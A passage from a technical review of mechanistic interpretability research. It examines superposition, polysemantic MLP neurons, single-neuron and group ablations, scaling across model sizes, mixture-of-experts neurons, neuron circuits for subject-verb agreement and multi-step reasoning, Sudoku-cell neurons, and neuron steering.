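Some of these networks also contained neurons whose only function was to remove interference. Suppose a neuron has a read weight of 2 for feature A and −½ for feature B, with output weights of ½ and 2. When A is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which correctly adds 1 to the output for A but also adds 4 to the output for B. When B is −1, the activation is ½, which correctly adds 1 to the output for B and only ¼ to the output for A. A therefore interferes with B much more than B interferes with A. A second neuron then fires on A and pushes the output for B below zero,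 where the final ReLU removes it. Although this second neuron tracks A, ablating it could leave the output for A correct and create a false signal for B.

Later theory suggests how much computation superposition allows. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes an MLP layer that takes m sparse yes-or-no features and closely approximates, for every pair, whether both are present. The number of pairs grows as m², but the number of neurons needed grows only as m^(2/3), apart from logarithmic factors. Each neuron receives input from a random selection of features, and the layer computes the result for a pair by averaging over all the neurons that receive input from both features.

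However, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that for a broad class of tasks, including pairwise logical operations, n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. They can store far more, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. These results concern what networks can do in principle, and they don't show that training a language model produces the same designs. But they make it plausible that an MLP layer could compute far more features than it has neurons, with each feature spread over many neurons.

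### Three ambiguous neurons for "social security"

Phrases such as "social security" are well suited to superposition. There are far too many common phrases for each to have its own neuron, and only one two-token phrase can end at a given token, so two of them never interfere with each other there. A neuron can also detect a phrase sharply by combining a signal that the previous token was "social" with a signal that the current token is "security", and activating only if the total passes a threshold that neither signal reaches alone.

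Gurnee and colleagues added up the activations of three neurons in the same layer. Each neuron is mostly inactive on phrases that contain only "social" or only "security", but it responds more strongly to some unrelated phrases than to "social security", so no threshold on a single neuron can separate the phrase from everything else.

The sum of the three activations picks out the phrase almost perfectly because the neurons are ambiguous in different ways. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each neuron has an activation of 1.0 on "social security", while "prime factors" produces activations of 1.6, 0.1 and 0. The first neuron alone responds more strongly to "prime factors", but the sum is higher for "social security", at 3.0 compared with 1.7.

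The model may use more than three neurons for the phrase, because later layers would benefit from a wide gap between the phrase and everything else, while a classifier can score almost perfectly with a narrow one. Gurnee and colleagues found that one to five neurons usually stood out for a compound word, but that the top 50 neurons in a layer all still had high F1 scores. As they let probes use more neurons, the error fell and then levelled off. They suggest that the number of neurons at which it levelled off may indicate how many the model uses. These tests compared each phrase only with phrases sharing one of its words, so some of the extra neurons may have been responding to differences in context.

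In the two-dimensional construction, packing in more features required longer vectors and more negative thresholds. Gurnee and colleagues also found large read weights paired with large negative thresholds in the early layers of every Pythia model they studied, most clearly in the first quarter of the layers. They interpret this as a sign of heavier superposition there. However, the construction describes feature storage rather than neurons, and they accept that something else could produce the same pattern.

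All this evidence comes from activations and weights. The researchers added up the three neurons themselves. It remains to be shown that later layers do the same, or that removing the neurons would change what the model predicts after "social security".

### Compressing 8,192 neurons into 1,024

The true features of an ordinary language model are unknown, so it is hard to say how many neurons each one occupies. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) avoided this problem in *Sparse Transformer* by building a model whose neurons are easy to interpret and then compressing one of its layers. The five-layer model was trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories generated by GPT-4. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight with the highest activations at each token pass on their output.

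This limit made the neurons specialise. One fires on planning verbs such as "plan" and "discuss", and another on loud noises. A language model wrote descriptions of 100 random neurons and used them to predict whether each neuron would fire on new text. Its predictions were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for neurons in an ordinary model with the same loss and 50 percent for guessing.

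Korznikov and colleagues then trained a dense layer, with 1,024 neurons and no limit on how many could be active, to reproduce the outputs of the model's middle MLP layer from the same inputs. Its normalised squared error was 0.078, where 0 would be perfect. The dense layer had only one neuron for every eight in the sparse layer, so its neurons had to share the work of the sparse ones.

To find out how, the researchers took all the tokens on which a given sparse neuron fired and averaged each dense neuron's activation over them. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80 percent of the total activation. In the reverse test, on tokens where a given dense neuron was active, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80 percent. The two figures are consistent, because there are eight times as many sparse neurons as dense ones, and if each sparse neuron involves 20 dense neurons, each dense neuron should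 be involved with about 160 sparse neurons on average.

Dense neuron 310 mainly combines four sparse neurons with nothing obvious in common. One fires on "own" and promotes words for body parts, another fires on "they" and promotes verbs, a third fires on "together" and promotes the words "again" and "in", and the fourth fires on "upon" and promotes expressions of time.

The dense neurons' weights were mixtures too. For each dense neuron, Korznikov and colleagues averaged the write vectors of the sparse neurons it drew on, weighted by their shares. The average had a cosine similarity of about 0.60 with the dense neuron's own write vector, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the pairings. The result for read weights was similar. So when a dense neuron fires on one concept, it also writes part of the output for many other concepts, which the remaining neurons have to cancel or outweigh.

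The figures of 20 and 150 are shares of activation, not of causal effect. Korznikov and colleagues report no ablations of the dense neurons, and each neuron's contribution also depends on its write vector. Seven other sparse neurons are usually active at the same token, so the measure can also count dense neurons that respond to something else in the text.

The toy networks tended to keep co-occurring features apart, but in the distilled layer, sparse neurons that often fired together had more similar sets of dense neurons than those that rarely did. This apparent conflict may come from the averaging, since averages taken over many of the same tokens would look similar even if the underlying neurons were quite different.

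The experiment also can't establish whether ordinary models use superposition, because it started with thousands of specialised neurons and compressed them into too small a space. It shows how compression affects such features when they come from real text rather than randomly generated data.

### Why removing one of 20 neurons may change nothing

We can use these figures to build an idealised layer. It has 1,024 neurons, each either on (1) or off (0), and 8,192 features, eight of which are present at any token. Every feature turns on a random set of 20 neurons. Suppose one feature is a concept we care about, and a later unit adds up that concept's 20 neurons and fires if the sum is at least 12.

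When the concept is present, all 20 neurons are on. When it is absent, each of the eight features present has a 2 percent chance of turning on any given neuron. A given neuron is therefore on at about 15 percent of tokens without the concept, and the sum for the 20 neurons averages about 3. If the features are independent, the sum reaches 12 at only about four tokens in a million.

The average feature in this layer is present at about one token in 1,000. At that frequency, less than 1 percent of a single neuron's firings occur where the concept is present, compared with more than 99 percent of the later unit's. As with the rare concepts discussed earlier, this would be easy to miss on a balanced test set, where the single neuron would have an F1 of 0.93.

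The table shows how ablating some of the 20 neurons while the concept is present would affect the later unit and a second unit whose activation is proportional to the sum.

| Neurons ablated | Sum | Unit with a threshold of 12 | Unit proportional to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | Fires | 100% |
| 1 | 19 | Fires | 95% |
| 8 | 12 | Fires | 60% |
| 9 | 11 | Silent | 55% |
| 20 | 0 | Silent | 0% |

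For the unit with a threshold, removing one neuron leaves 19 and changes nothing. The same is true for each of the 20, although the unit depends entirely on them as a group. Patching in the other direction, by turning on one neuron when the concept is absent, doesn't help either, because it raises the sum only from about 3 to about 4, still far below the threshold. This is worse than the case of the two French neurons that could each silence a later neuron, because either of those was enough alone and patching would have exposed both.

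A single neuron can have an effect of exactly zero only if the concept is spread over many neurons and later units have a threshold. If later units respond in proportion to their input instead, each neuron contributes 5 percent, which a sensitive enough measurement would detect. Later neurons in a real model probably include both kinds and many in between.

Ablating one of the 20 neurons also removes a twentieth of the signal for each of about 160 other features. The neuron is active on 15 percent of tokens, and the concept is absent from nearly all of them, so any rise in average loss would mostly reflect damage to other features.

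Real features probably don't use their neurons equally. The small groups of neurons that stood out for compound words suggest that uneven sharing is common. If one neuron supplies a third of a feature's signal and many others each supply a little, ablating that one neuron could have a large effect.

### Rival explanations

Superposition fits the evidence, but other mechanisms can also make neurons respond to mixed inputs or make ablations ineffective. Barez and colleagues say superposition is still a hypothesis in large language models. They point out that polysemantic neurons don't prove it, and that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even in networks without superposition.

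Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that polysemanticity can arise by accident, even when there are enough neurons for every feature. A network's random starting weights may favour the same neuron for two features, and training can then strengthen the overlap. If 100 features each settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, we would expect about five pairs to share a neuron, even though more than 900 neurons would be unused.

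Accidental sharing doesn't explain weak ablations, however, because removing the only neuron that carries two features should damage both. To tell accident from superposition, researchers could train the same model again from different starting weights and check which pairings reappear. Accidental pairings should change at random, while those due to superposition should partly persist, because in the toy networks they depended strongly on which features occur together.

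Even with superposition, ablating a single neuron can have a strong effect. Gurnee and colleagues imagine 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one of romance novels. The layer would hold 200 features, but because the two kinds of text rarely mix, the model could tell from context which feature a neuron represents. Each feature would still depend on a single neuron. A model might also have no more features than neurons but represent them along directions that don't line up with the neurons. Every concept would then be spread over many neurons without superposition, and ablating one neuron would have as weak an effect as when superposition spreads the concept.

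This last case differs from superposition in the number of features. If the features have independent directions and don't outnumber the neurons, some linear transformation of the activations can recover every feature without interference, but this is impossible when there are more features than neurons. Gurnee and colleagues argue that there must be more, because GPT-3 can probably recognise more people than it has neurons (roughly five million), and recognising a name that spans several tokens requires a nonlinearity. They estimate this from the model's abilities and do not count its features directly.

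A concept may also involve several neurons because it is made up of other features, as "athlete" may combine neurons for different sports. Usually only one of those neurons will fire for each person, whereas neurons in superposition should all fire on the same example. This check doesn't work for a concept like "living female soccer player", where the neurons for each part fire together. In that case, it helps to see what else the neurons respond to. A neuron for one part should have a coherent meaning of its own, such as being alive, whereas a neuron in superposition should respond to unrelated things.

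A larger model may also split a concept that a smaller one treats as a single feature. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of text in capital letters, where a model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting. As with the unit for beds in the scene network, ablating one of these neurons could make the model's predictions much worse on a few examples while barely changing its average performance.

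Redundancy, where any one of several neurons is enough, may explain the French neurons better than superposition does. These neurons fire almost only on French. Gurnee and colleagues expect a property like language to be hard to store in superposition because it is useful on nearly every token of a passage and occurs together with many other features. The model also has to build it up from many small pieces of evidence, so there is no sharp boundary between present and absent.

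Finally, the neuron may only respond to something the model has already computed elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues faced this uncertainty with neurons that track a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person is alive. Ablating these neurons one at a time had very little effect on the model's ability to classify people by the same facts. The researchers could not tell whether the neurons were merely responding to a fact computed earlier or whether other neurons were compensating for the loss.

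The explanations make different predictions about a group of neurons that all track one concept:

| Explanation | What else each neuron fires on | Ablating one | Ablating the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition across many neurons | Many unrelated things | Little or no effect on the concept | Large effect, with some damage to unrelated concepts |
| Separate neurons for parts of a broad concept | Little outside its own part | Large effect on a few examples, none on the rest | Large effect on all examples |
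| Redundant copies | Very little | Little or no effect | Large effect, mostly on the concept |
| Bystanders | Anything | No effect | No effect |

The table omits chance overlap because that requires only one neuron per feature. It also omits concepts built from co-occurring parts, because the effect of removing one part depends on whether the task needs that part.

Ablating the neurons cumulatively would give more information than the two extremes. If the neurons were bystanders, the output would never change. If they were redundant copies, it would hold steady until the last copy was gone. If they held the concept in superposition, it would decline gradually or drop at an intermediate point, such as the ninth neuron in the idealised layer. Patching the neurons one by one into a prompt without the concept should also separate the last two cases, because a single redundant copy could produce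 the effect but a single neuron in superposition would not.

Korznikov and colleagues' distilled layer would be a good place to try this. The original layer provides the list of features and the vector each one should write, so researchers could remove a feature's 20 or so dense neurons in turn and measure how much of that vector is left.

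## How the pattern changes with model size

If networks use superposition because they have too few neurons, adding neurons might reduce it. But larger models also learn more features, so they may be just as short of neurons as small ones. Evidence so far suggests that larger models have neurons that detect some concepts better, but that each of these neurons has less effect on the output.

### Seven models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters

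Gurnee and colleagues compared seven Pythia models. All seven trained for the same number of steps on the same data in the same order, so the differences between them should come from size. The smallest has 12,288 MLP neurons in 6 layers, and the largest has 524,288 in 32 layers.

For each of more than 100 features, the researchers trained sparse probes on every layer, reducing the probe size from 256 neurons to one. They took the best layer in each model and averaged the F1 scores within groups of related features. In this comparison, a representation is sparser if a probe with only a few neurons does nearly as well as one with many.

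On average, representations became sparser as models got larger, but not for every kind of feature. Representations of programming languages and of facts about people, such as their occupation, became sparser. Those of parts of speech and compound words changed surprisingly little. For some of the simplest properties of a token's text, the smallest models seemed to have the sparsest representations.

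Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the quantization hypothesis explains part of the pattern. Under this hypothesis, models learn features roughly in order of how much each one reduces the loss, and larger models learn more of them. Parts of speech are so useful that even the smallest model learns them. Many facts about people are less useful, and only a large enough model has a single neuron for them.

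The other process, neuron splitting, has the opposite effect. A larger model can replace one broad neuron with several narrower ones, as in the earlier example of text in capital letters. A probe for the broad concept then needs several neurons, so the representation looks less sparse even if each neuron has become more precise. The evidence for splitting here is indirect because it comes from probe scores. For future work, Gurnee and colleagues propose testing it more directly by predicting a broad neuron's activation from the sum of a few narrower ones.

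The one-neuron scores also describe only the best detector of each feature, and the largest model has about 43 times as many neurons to choose from as the smallest. A higher score shows that the larger model contains at least one good detector, not that its typical neuron is cleaner. Korznikov and colleagues found that making an ordinary MLP 32 times wider in the TinyStories models raised the interpretability score of randomly chosen neurons only from 0.565 to 0.667, where guessing would score 0.5.

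All seven models showed signs of superposition regardless of size, most strongly in their early layers. Neurons for broad contexts, such as French text or Python code, were mostly in the middle layers.

### Dedicated and unused neurons in OPT

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found a different pattern in the early layers of another model family, OPT. They recorded activations in models ranging from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so a neuron that isn't firing has an activation of exactly zero.

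The larger models had more neurons that detect a single token or a few related ones. To count as a token detector, a neuron had to fire at least 95 percent of the time its tokens appeared, and those tokens had to account for at least 95 percent of its activations. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons. One fires on "weather" in several spellings, and its write vector promotes "patterns" and "conditions" and suppresses "weather".

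In some early layers of the same model, however, over 70 percent of the neurons never fired across more than 20 million tokens of varied text. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that superposition comes from a shortage of neurons. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers deal mostly with words and short phrases, which are few enough for some to have their own neurons. Their explanation is nearly the opposite of what Gurnee and colleagues concluded about Pythia.

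Both could be partly right. A vocabulary contains a limited number of tokens, but there are far more phrases, and the strongest evidence of superposition in Pythia comes from phrases. The silent neurons may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample. Or they may be an accident of training, because a ReLU neuron that always outputs zero receives no gradient, so its own weights stop learning. In that case, a model would be able to use fewer neurons than it has. Voita and colleagues did not ablate any neurons, so their results don't show how much the token detectors affect predictions.

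### One French neuron in a small and a large model

Gurnee and colleagues ablated neurons that respond to a whole context, including neurons for French, for code in the programming language Go and for US patent documents. Setting one of these neurons to zero raised the loss on the kind of text it responds to and hardly changed it on other kinds, so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the increase.

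For the French neurons, the rise was 8 percent in the smallest model and 0.2 percent in the largest, so the effect was 40 times smaller in a model with about 43 times as many neurons. This roughly fits an effect inversely proportional to the number of neurons, but two models are too few to establish that relationship, because a power law can be drawn through any two points.

The close match between 40 and 43 is also partly luck. If 8 and 0.2 percent are rounded figures, the effect could have fallen by anywhere from 30-fold to 57-fold. Because the larger model starts with a lower loss, the same percentage is a smaller absolute change, so the absolute effect must have fallen by a larger factor than the percentage effect.

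Training can change a neuron's effect almost as much as model size did here. In Pythia 70M, the effect of ablating the German neuron grew at least 25-fold during training. If large models start relying on their context neurons earlier or later in training than small ones, comparing finished models mixes the effects of size and training.

Average loss can hide large effects on particular predictions. Quirke and colleagues also tested the German neuron on 189 three-token sequences, and ablating it more than doubled the loss. They had chosen sequences where the neuron mattered, so the set isn't typical of German text. But a similar search in Pythia 6.9B might find predictions that depend heavily on its French neuron, even though ablating that neuron changes average loss by only 0.2 percent.

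### How a neuron can be cleaner and matter less

How clean a neuron is depends on how many features share it. How much it matters to one feature depends on how many neurons that feature uses. Both can change at once, as in this example with invented numbers:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1,000 | 40,000 |
| Features | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Neurons used by each feature | 5 | 20 |
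| Features sharing each neuron | 20 | 10 |
| One neuron's share of a feature's signal | 20% | 5% |

Each neuron in the large model responds to half as many features as one in the small model, so its activations would look more selective. But it supplies only a quarter as much of any feature's signal, so ablating it would weaken that feature less.

Facts about people are among the features whose representations became sparser as models grew, yet ablating single neurons for them had very little effect.

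If the French neuron still fires throughout French text, splitting is probably not the whole explanation. The large model may have more French detectors, or it may get the same information from earlier words through its attention heads. Ablating all its French neurons together should raise the loss much more in the first case than in the second.

A small model may also need its language neurons more than a large one does. Quirke and colleagues speculate that the German neuron reduces interference by stopping similar-looking text in other languages from activating the later neurons that depend on it. If a larger model has less of this interference, it would need such a neuron less.

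### What theory predicts about width

The best-developed theory of superposition and model size concerns the width of the residual stream, not the number of MLP neurons. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) started from the toy network of Elhage and colleagues and gave its features different frequencies, since some words and ideas are much more common than others. They could also make superposition weaker or stronger by changing one training setting, weight decay.

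With weak superposition, the network represents only the most common features, and its loss comes from those it leaves out. How fast the loss falls with width then depends on how quickly the features become rarer. With strong superposition, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from interference. If n directions of length 1 share m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two of them must be at least

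√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

When n is much larger than m, this is about 1/√m. The loss depends on the square of the interference, so it should fall roughly as 1/m. It did so in the toy networks across a wide range of feature frequencies. Networks with stronger superposition also had lower losses than others of the same width, so there is little reason to expect superposition to disappear in larger models.

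Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each vocabulary token as a feature and its row in the output matrix as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between directions fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width. The part of the loss that depends on size fell as 1/m^0.91, close to the prediction. However, these models become deeper as they become wider, so the fit can't show how much of the improvement comes from width alone.

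The residual stream has 512 dimensions in Pythia 70M and 4,096 in Pythia 6.9B. If the theory applies, the typical squared overlap between stored features should be about one-eighth as large in the larger model. That would make features easier to tell apart, although they would still be in superposition.

The theory explains why interference falls with width, but it doesn't predict cleaner MLP neurons or the 40-fold drop in the French neuron's effect. In the toy networks, the number of features with small overlaps could grow roughly as m², a 64-fold increase between these two models, while the number of neurons in each layer grew only eightfold. If the larger model filled all the available space in its residual stream, each neuron might have to handle more features than in the smaller model.

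More recent work measures overlap in how the whole network responds to its input. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws*, call this gradient superposition. For a given input, let J be the table of how fast each output changes with each input coordinate. They calculate

G = average of JᵀJ over many inputs

F = √(sum of the squares of all entries of G)

An off-diagonal entry of G is large if two input coordinates tend to change the output in the same way. The diagonal entries measure how strongly the output responds to each coordinate. F therefore combines the overlap between coordinates' effects with the output's sensitivity to each coordinate.

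Sun and colleagues trained language models of 152 shapes, from deep and narrow to shallow and wide, with 0.3 to 50 million parameters. Among models of the same size, those with lower F tended to have lower loss, with a correlation of at least 0.95 at every size from 10 million parameters up. At 1 and 1.6 million parameters there was no such relationship.

In their fits, the best depth grew as the number of parameters to the power 0.46. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to depth times width squared, so a model with ten times as many parameters would be about 2.9 times as deep and 1.9 times as wide. If interference falls as 1/m, it would then fall by slightly less than half, so most of the added parameters would not go towards reducing it. But F is not a count of features, as Sun and colleagues point out, and it doesn't show what any single neuron contributes.

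### Models with more than 10 billion parameters

No published experiment appears to have ablated a single MLP neuron for a named concept in a model with more than 10 billion parameters. Studies of larger models have ablated groups of neurons or other kinds of units.

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) come closest to testing how the pattern changes with model size. In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, they looked for the smallest set of "critical neurons" whose removal would raise perplexity at least tenfold. They added noise to the input, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and set the top ones to zero one by one until the model collapsed. Most of the critical units appear to be coordinates of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, not MLP neurons.

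In a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, removing three units was enough to nearly eliminate the probability of "Paris" as the answer when the model was asked for the capital of France. The probability was 74 percent after the first unit was removed, 46 percent after the second was also removed, and 0.0005 percent after all three were removed. In Llama-3.2-1B, Qin and colleagues tested removing every combination of the four critical units. Removing any one raised perplexity from 17.9 to at most 18.5, and removing any three raised it to at most 24.9, but removing all four raised it to about 1.6 million.

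Removing these units destroys every ability the researchers tested, so they are not concept detectors. But they do show that a failed single-unit ablation can be just as misleading in a large model as in a small one, and that individual units don't always matter less in larger models. Removing three units collapsed the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 0.5 billion parameters. It took 45 units to collapse the 32-billion-parameter model, but only three to collapse the 72-billion-parameter one.

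In models with more than 10 billion parameters, the evidence on MLP neurons that track a concept concerns groups of neurons rather than individual ones. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing groups of neurons associated with particular languages and cultures raised perplexity in models including Gemma-3-12B, while zeroing random neurons had a negligible effect.

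*Language Arithmetics* (2025) covers models of up to 32 billion parameters. Setting the neurons for a language to zero did not stop Mistral-Nemo (12 billion parameters) from using that language, so the researchers had to set them to −2.5. Negative values make the neurons subtract their write vectors, so this result shows that the group can push the model away from a language. It does not show that the model needs the group to produce that language.

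### Mixture-of-experts models

Many of the largest models replace each MLP layer with a set of smaller MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. An expert's hidden units are also MLP neurons, but they receive only the tokens routed to that expert. If those tokens have something in common, the neurons may have fewer unrelated features to handle.

*Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) found that small mixture-of-experts networks were more monosemantic than ordinary networks with a comparable loss, though only on artificial data. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) used sparse probes on language models and found that neurons inside experts were less polysemantic than those in ordinary MLP layers.

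*Explaining the Roles of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs for Personalization* (2026) reports a similar advantage for features related to personalization, and the gap was still wide when the probe used only one neuron. However, the comparison favours the experts. The probes used only tokens that the router had already sent to the expert being probed. The researchers also chose the best expert by its accuracy on the test data, which gives a model with many experts more chances to produce a high score.

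The ablations inside experts also involve large groups of neurons. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranked the neurons of six models by their importance to a subject, then set the top 10 percent in every layer to zero. Without the top neurons for code, no model solved more than 0.4 percent of the problems on two programming tests. Without those for mathematics, none scored above 1.1 percent on a test of school-level word problems. Pruning the same number of neurons by the study's own method lowered scores by less than five percentage points. The sets included neurons that the models also use for other subjects, so part of the damage may not be specific to code or mathematics. Removing a tenth of all the neurons at once also can't show what any one of them does.

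No published study seems to have tested a single concept neuron inside an expert, and a test based on average loss might not reveal much. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed whole experts from OLMoE, a model that uses eight experts per layer for each token. In the early and middle layers tested, removing seven of the eight from one layer raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average. Ablating one neuron in one of those experts would probably have too small an effect to measure, whatever the neuron tracks. In the last layer, removing two experts raised the loss by 0.155, so a single-neuron experiment would be more likely to detect an effect there, especially on prompts chosen to depend on the concept.

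## Single neurons and small groups that do change the output

Several experiments published in 2026 found that single neurons or small groups can change a model's output. In Llama 3.1 8B, changing one MLP neuron often turns a right answer about state capitals into a wrong one, and about 200 neurons account for nearly all of the model's preference for the correct verb form. In a small transformer trained on Sudoku, one or two neurons per cell largely determine whether the model fills in that cell next. These results count against the suggestion in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* that individual neurons are not the best unit for understanding what causes a model's behaviour. In that paper's experiments, patching one neuron did not change any of GPT-2 XL's answers.

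### About 200 neurons for subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of sentence openings that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, such as "The secretaries near the cars" and "The secretary near the cars". For each of four sentence patterns, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 more to test it. Their measure, m, is the difference between the logits of the two verb forms.

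To test a circuit, they held units at their average activations and calculated two scores:

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit active − m₀) / (m in the intact model − m₀)

completeness = (m with the circuit ablated − m₀) / (m in the intact model − m₀)

Here m₀ is the value of m when every unit is at its average. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, despite the name, a completeness of 0. Faithfulness alone doesn't detect redundancy. If two neurons each carry the whole signal, a circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. But its completeness is also 1, because the other neuron still carries the signal when the circuit is ablated.

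The circuits were about 100 times smaller with MLP neurons than with coordinates of the MLP layer's output, which previous comparisons had used. This may be because a change in one neuron's activation moves the layer's output along that neuron's write vector, which generally affects all 4,096 coordinates. One large change in an activation becomes thousands of small changes in the output, so a circuit made of output coordinates has to include many coordinates to capture it.

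The attribution scores fit this explanation. Neurons had a wider spread of scores than output coordinates, with more extreme values, so fewer neurons added up to the same total effect. The highest-scoring neurons came from throughout the network, while the highest-scoring output coordinates were concentrated in the last two layers.

Arora and colleagues used attribution scores to choose from the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons. They first used integrated gradients, which averages the gradient at several points (ten in their tests) between a neuron's activations on the two sentences. They got smaller circuits from RelP (relevance patching), which needs only one backward pass.

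Like the first-order estimate described earlier, RelP multiplies the difference between the neuron's two activations by the slope of m, but it calculates the slope differently. After a normal forward pass, the backward pass treats as constants how much each attention head attends to each position, how much normalisation rescales the stream, and part of the activation function. Swish(z) is z multiplied by a number s(z) between 0 and 1, and RelP keeps s(z) at its value from the forward pass.

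Suppose z is 1, so Swish(z) is 0.73. The ordinary gradient there is 0.93, which predicts that lowering z to 0 would lower the output by 0.93. The output would fall by 0.73, as RelP's slope, s(1) = 0.73, predicts.

Gated neurons need another correction because their activation multiplies two readings of the stream. If the readings are 3 and 2 and the constant factor is 1, the activation is 6. Multiplying each reading by its gradient gives 3 × 2 and 2 × 3, which add up to 12, twice the activation. RelP therefore halves the gradient at each of these products. Without this "half rule", a path through five gated layers would count 32 times as much as it should.

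With RelP, circuits of about 200 neurons reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, and were about as small as circuits made from sparse autoencoder units. Arora and colleagues tested the neuron circuits with real ablations in the unmodified model, so the result doesn't depend on RelP's approximations. The completeness score was near zero, the best possible value, which means that no other group of MLP neurons could produce much of the same effect on these sentences.

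The circuit may have fewer than 200 different neurons, because a neuron that matters at two token positions counts twice. The attention heads kept running, and the other MLP neurons stayed at their average activations instead of at zero. The circuit therefore includes the neurons whose variation carries the subject's number, but not everything the model needs to produce a verb.

RelP can also miss neurons. In the earlier example of two French neurons that each keep a later neuron silent, RelP would give both a score of zero because the silent neuron's multiplier is zero. RelP also leaves out any effect a neuron has by changing where an attention head attends.

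Arora and colleagues looked more closely at a 500-unit circuit for sentence openings like "The secretaries near the cars". At the subject, the circuit contains mainly middle-layer neurons that respond to grammatical number, including one that fires on plural nouns in several languages. At the noun just before the verb, it contains mainly late-layer neurons related to the verb's form. Yao and colleagues found in Pythia 1B a similar division between detecting the subject's number and choosing the verb.

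### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also tested the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer in steps, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin.

For the Dallas question, they kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5 percent of the combined logits of the five most likely tokens, and left out 12 neurons that were active on every task. Of the remaining 257, they picked 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six clusters: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". They then multiplied the activations in one cluster at a time by a factor between −4 and 4 and checked the model's top prediction.

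Steering five of the six clusters changed the top prediction in a way that fitted the cluster's label. For example, suppressing the two "Texas" neurons made the model name another state's capital.

One neuron from the "say a capital" cluster, L23/N8079 (number 8079 in layer 23), had a large effect by itself. It is gated and has a negative activation on these questions, so it subtracts its write vector. Arora and colleagues multiplied its activation by factors from 0 to 2 on all 50 questions, and on most of them they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas".

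Changing one activation switched the output while the input stayed the same, which meets the definition of control given at the start. The new answer was also the intermediate step of the reasoning, which general damage would be unlikely to produce. But the neuron affects whether the model gives a capital at all, not whether that capital is Austin or Sacramento. All 50 questions ask for a capital, so it remains to be shown that activating the neuron in a question about something else would produce one.

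The "state" cluster was the exception: its six neurons had high attribution scores and descriptions that matched the label, but steering them did not change the top prediction. So even a working circuit can contain neurons that track a concept in the question without determining the answer.

The attribution score may explain part of this. It measures a neuron's contribution to the combined logits of five tokens, so a neuron that raises "Austin" and "Texas" equally can score highly without affecting which comes first. The model may also not need the word "state", since a question that mentions a capital and Dallas already points to Austin. Or some of the 234 traced neurons outside the clusters may carry the same information. Measuring the logit difference between "Austin" and "Texas" could detect effects too small to change the top prediction.

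### Neurons for single Sudoku cells

In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) found an even closer match between neurons and concepts. They trained an eight-layer transformer on step-by-step solutions to 2.7 million Sudoku puzzles, and it solved 97.5 percent of new puzzles. Each token names a cell and the digit to write in it, so there are 81 × 9 = 729 possible placements.

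They looked for neurons in the last MLP layer that respond when a cell has only one possible digit left. For every pair of cell and neuron, they took the neuron's average activation when the cell had one possible digit and subtracted its highest average for any other number of possible digits. Most differences were close to zero, but 91 neurons had a difference above 3. Of the 81 cells, 71 had one such neuron and ten had two.

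Kniazev and Fijalkow then took 1,000 boards on which two cells each had only one possible digit. The model was about to fill one of these cells, and they set that cell's neuron or neurons to their average activations. The logit of the cell's correct digit fell by 11.4 and its probability by 59 percentage points, while the logit of the other cell's correct digit rose by 0.66. Because both measurements come from the same run, general damage to the model can't explain the difference.

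The neuron makes the model fill in this cell now rather than another one, but it doesn't determine which digit goes there. Its write vector raises all nine digits of its cell by nearly the same amount, about 3 logits on average, and hardly affects other cells. The 3-logit figure comes from the weights, so it is probably per unit of activation, which would explain why ablation had a larger effect. Before the last MLP layer, the correct digit already ranks first among the nine in 98.8 percent of cases.

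The conditions were unusually favourable for finding such neurons. The last layer has 3,456 neurons and there are only 81 cells, so the task doesn't require superposition, and no later layers can counteract an ablation. A language model has far more concepts to represent, and most of its neurons are in earlier layers.

### When steering one neuron works

Steering a neuron can fail because the change is too small to affect the answer or so large that the model produces nonsense. In *Leverage Is Not Reach*, Liu (2026) measured the range between these two extremes by adding different amounts of a neuron's write vector to the residual stream.

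The scale is different from the one Ahmad and colleagues used, which compares a new activation with the neuron's usual ones. Liu compares the added vector with the whole residual stream:

g = length of the added vector / length of the residual stream

Later layers rescale the stream before they read it, so what matters is how far the addition turns it towards the write vector. The two are usually almost at right angles to begin with. The cosine of the angle between the new stream and the write vector, which Liu uses to measure control, is then

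alignment = g / √(1 + g²)

Alignment is 0 with no addition and approaches 1 as the added vector overwhelms everything else in the stream.

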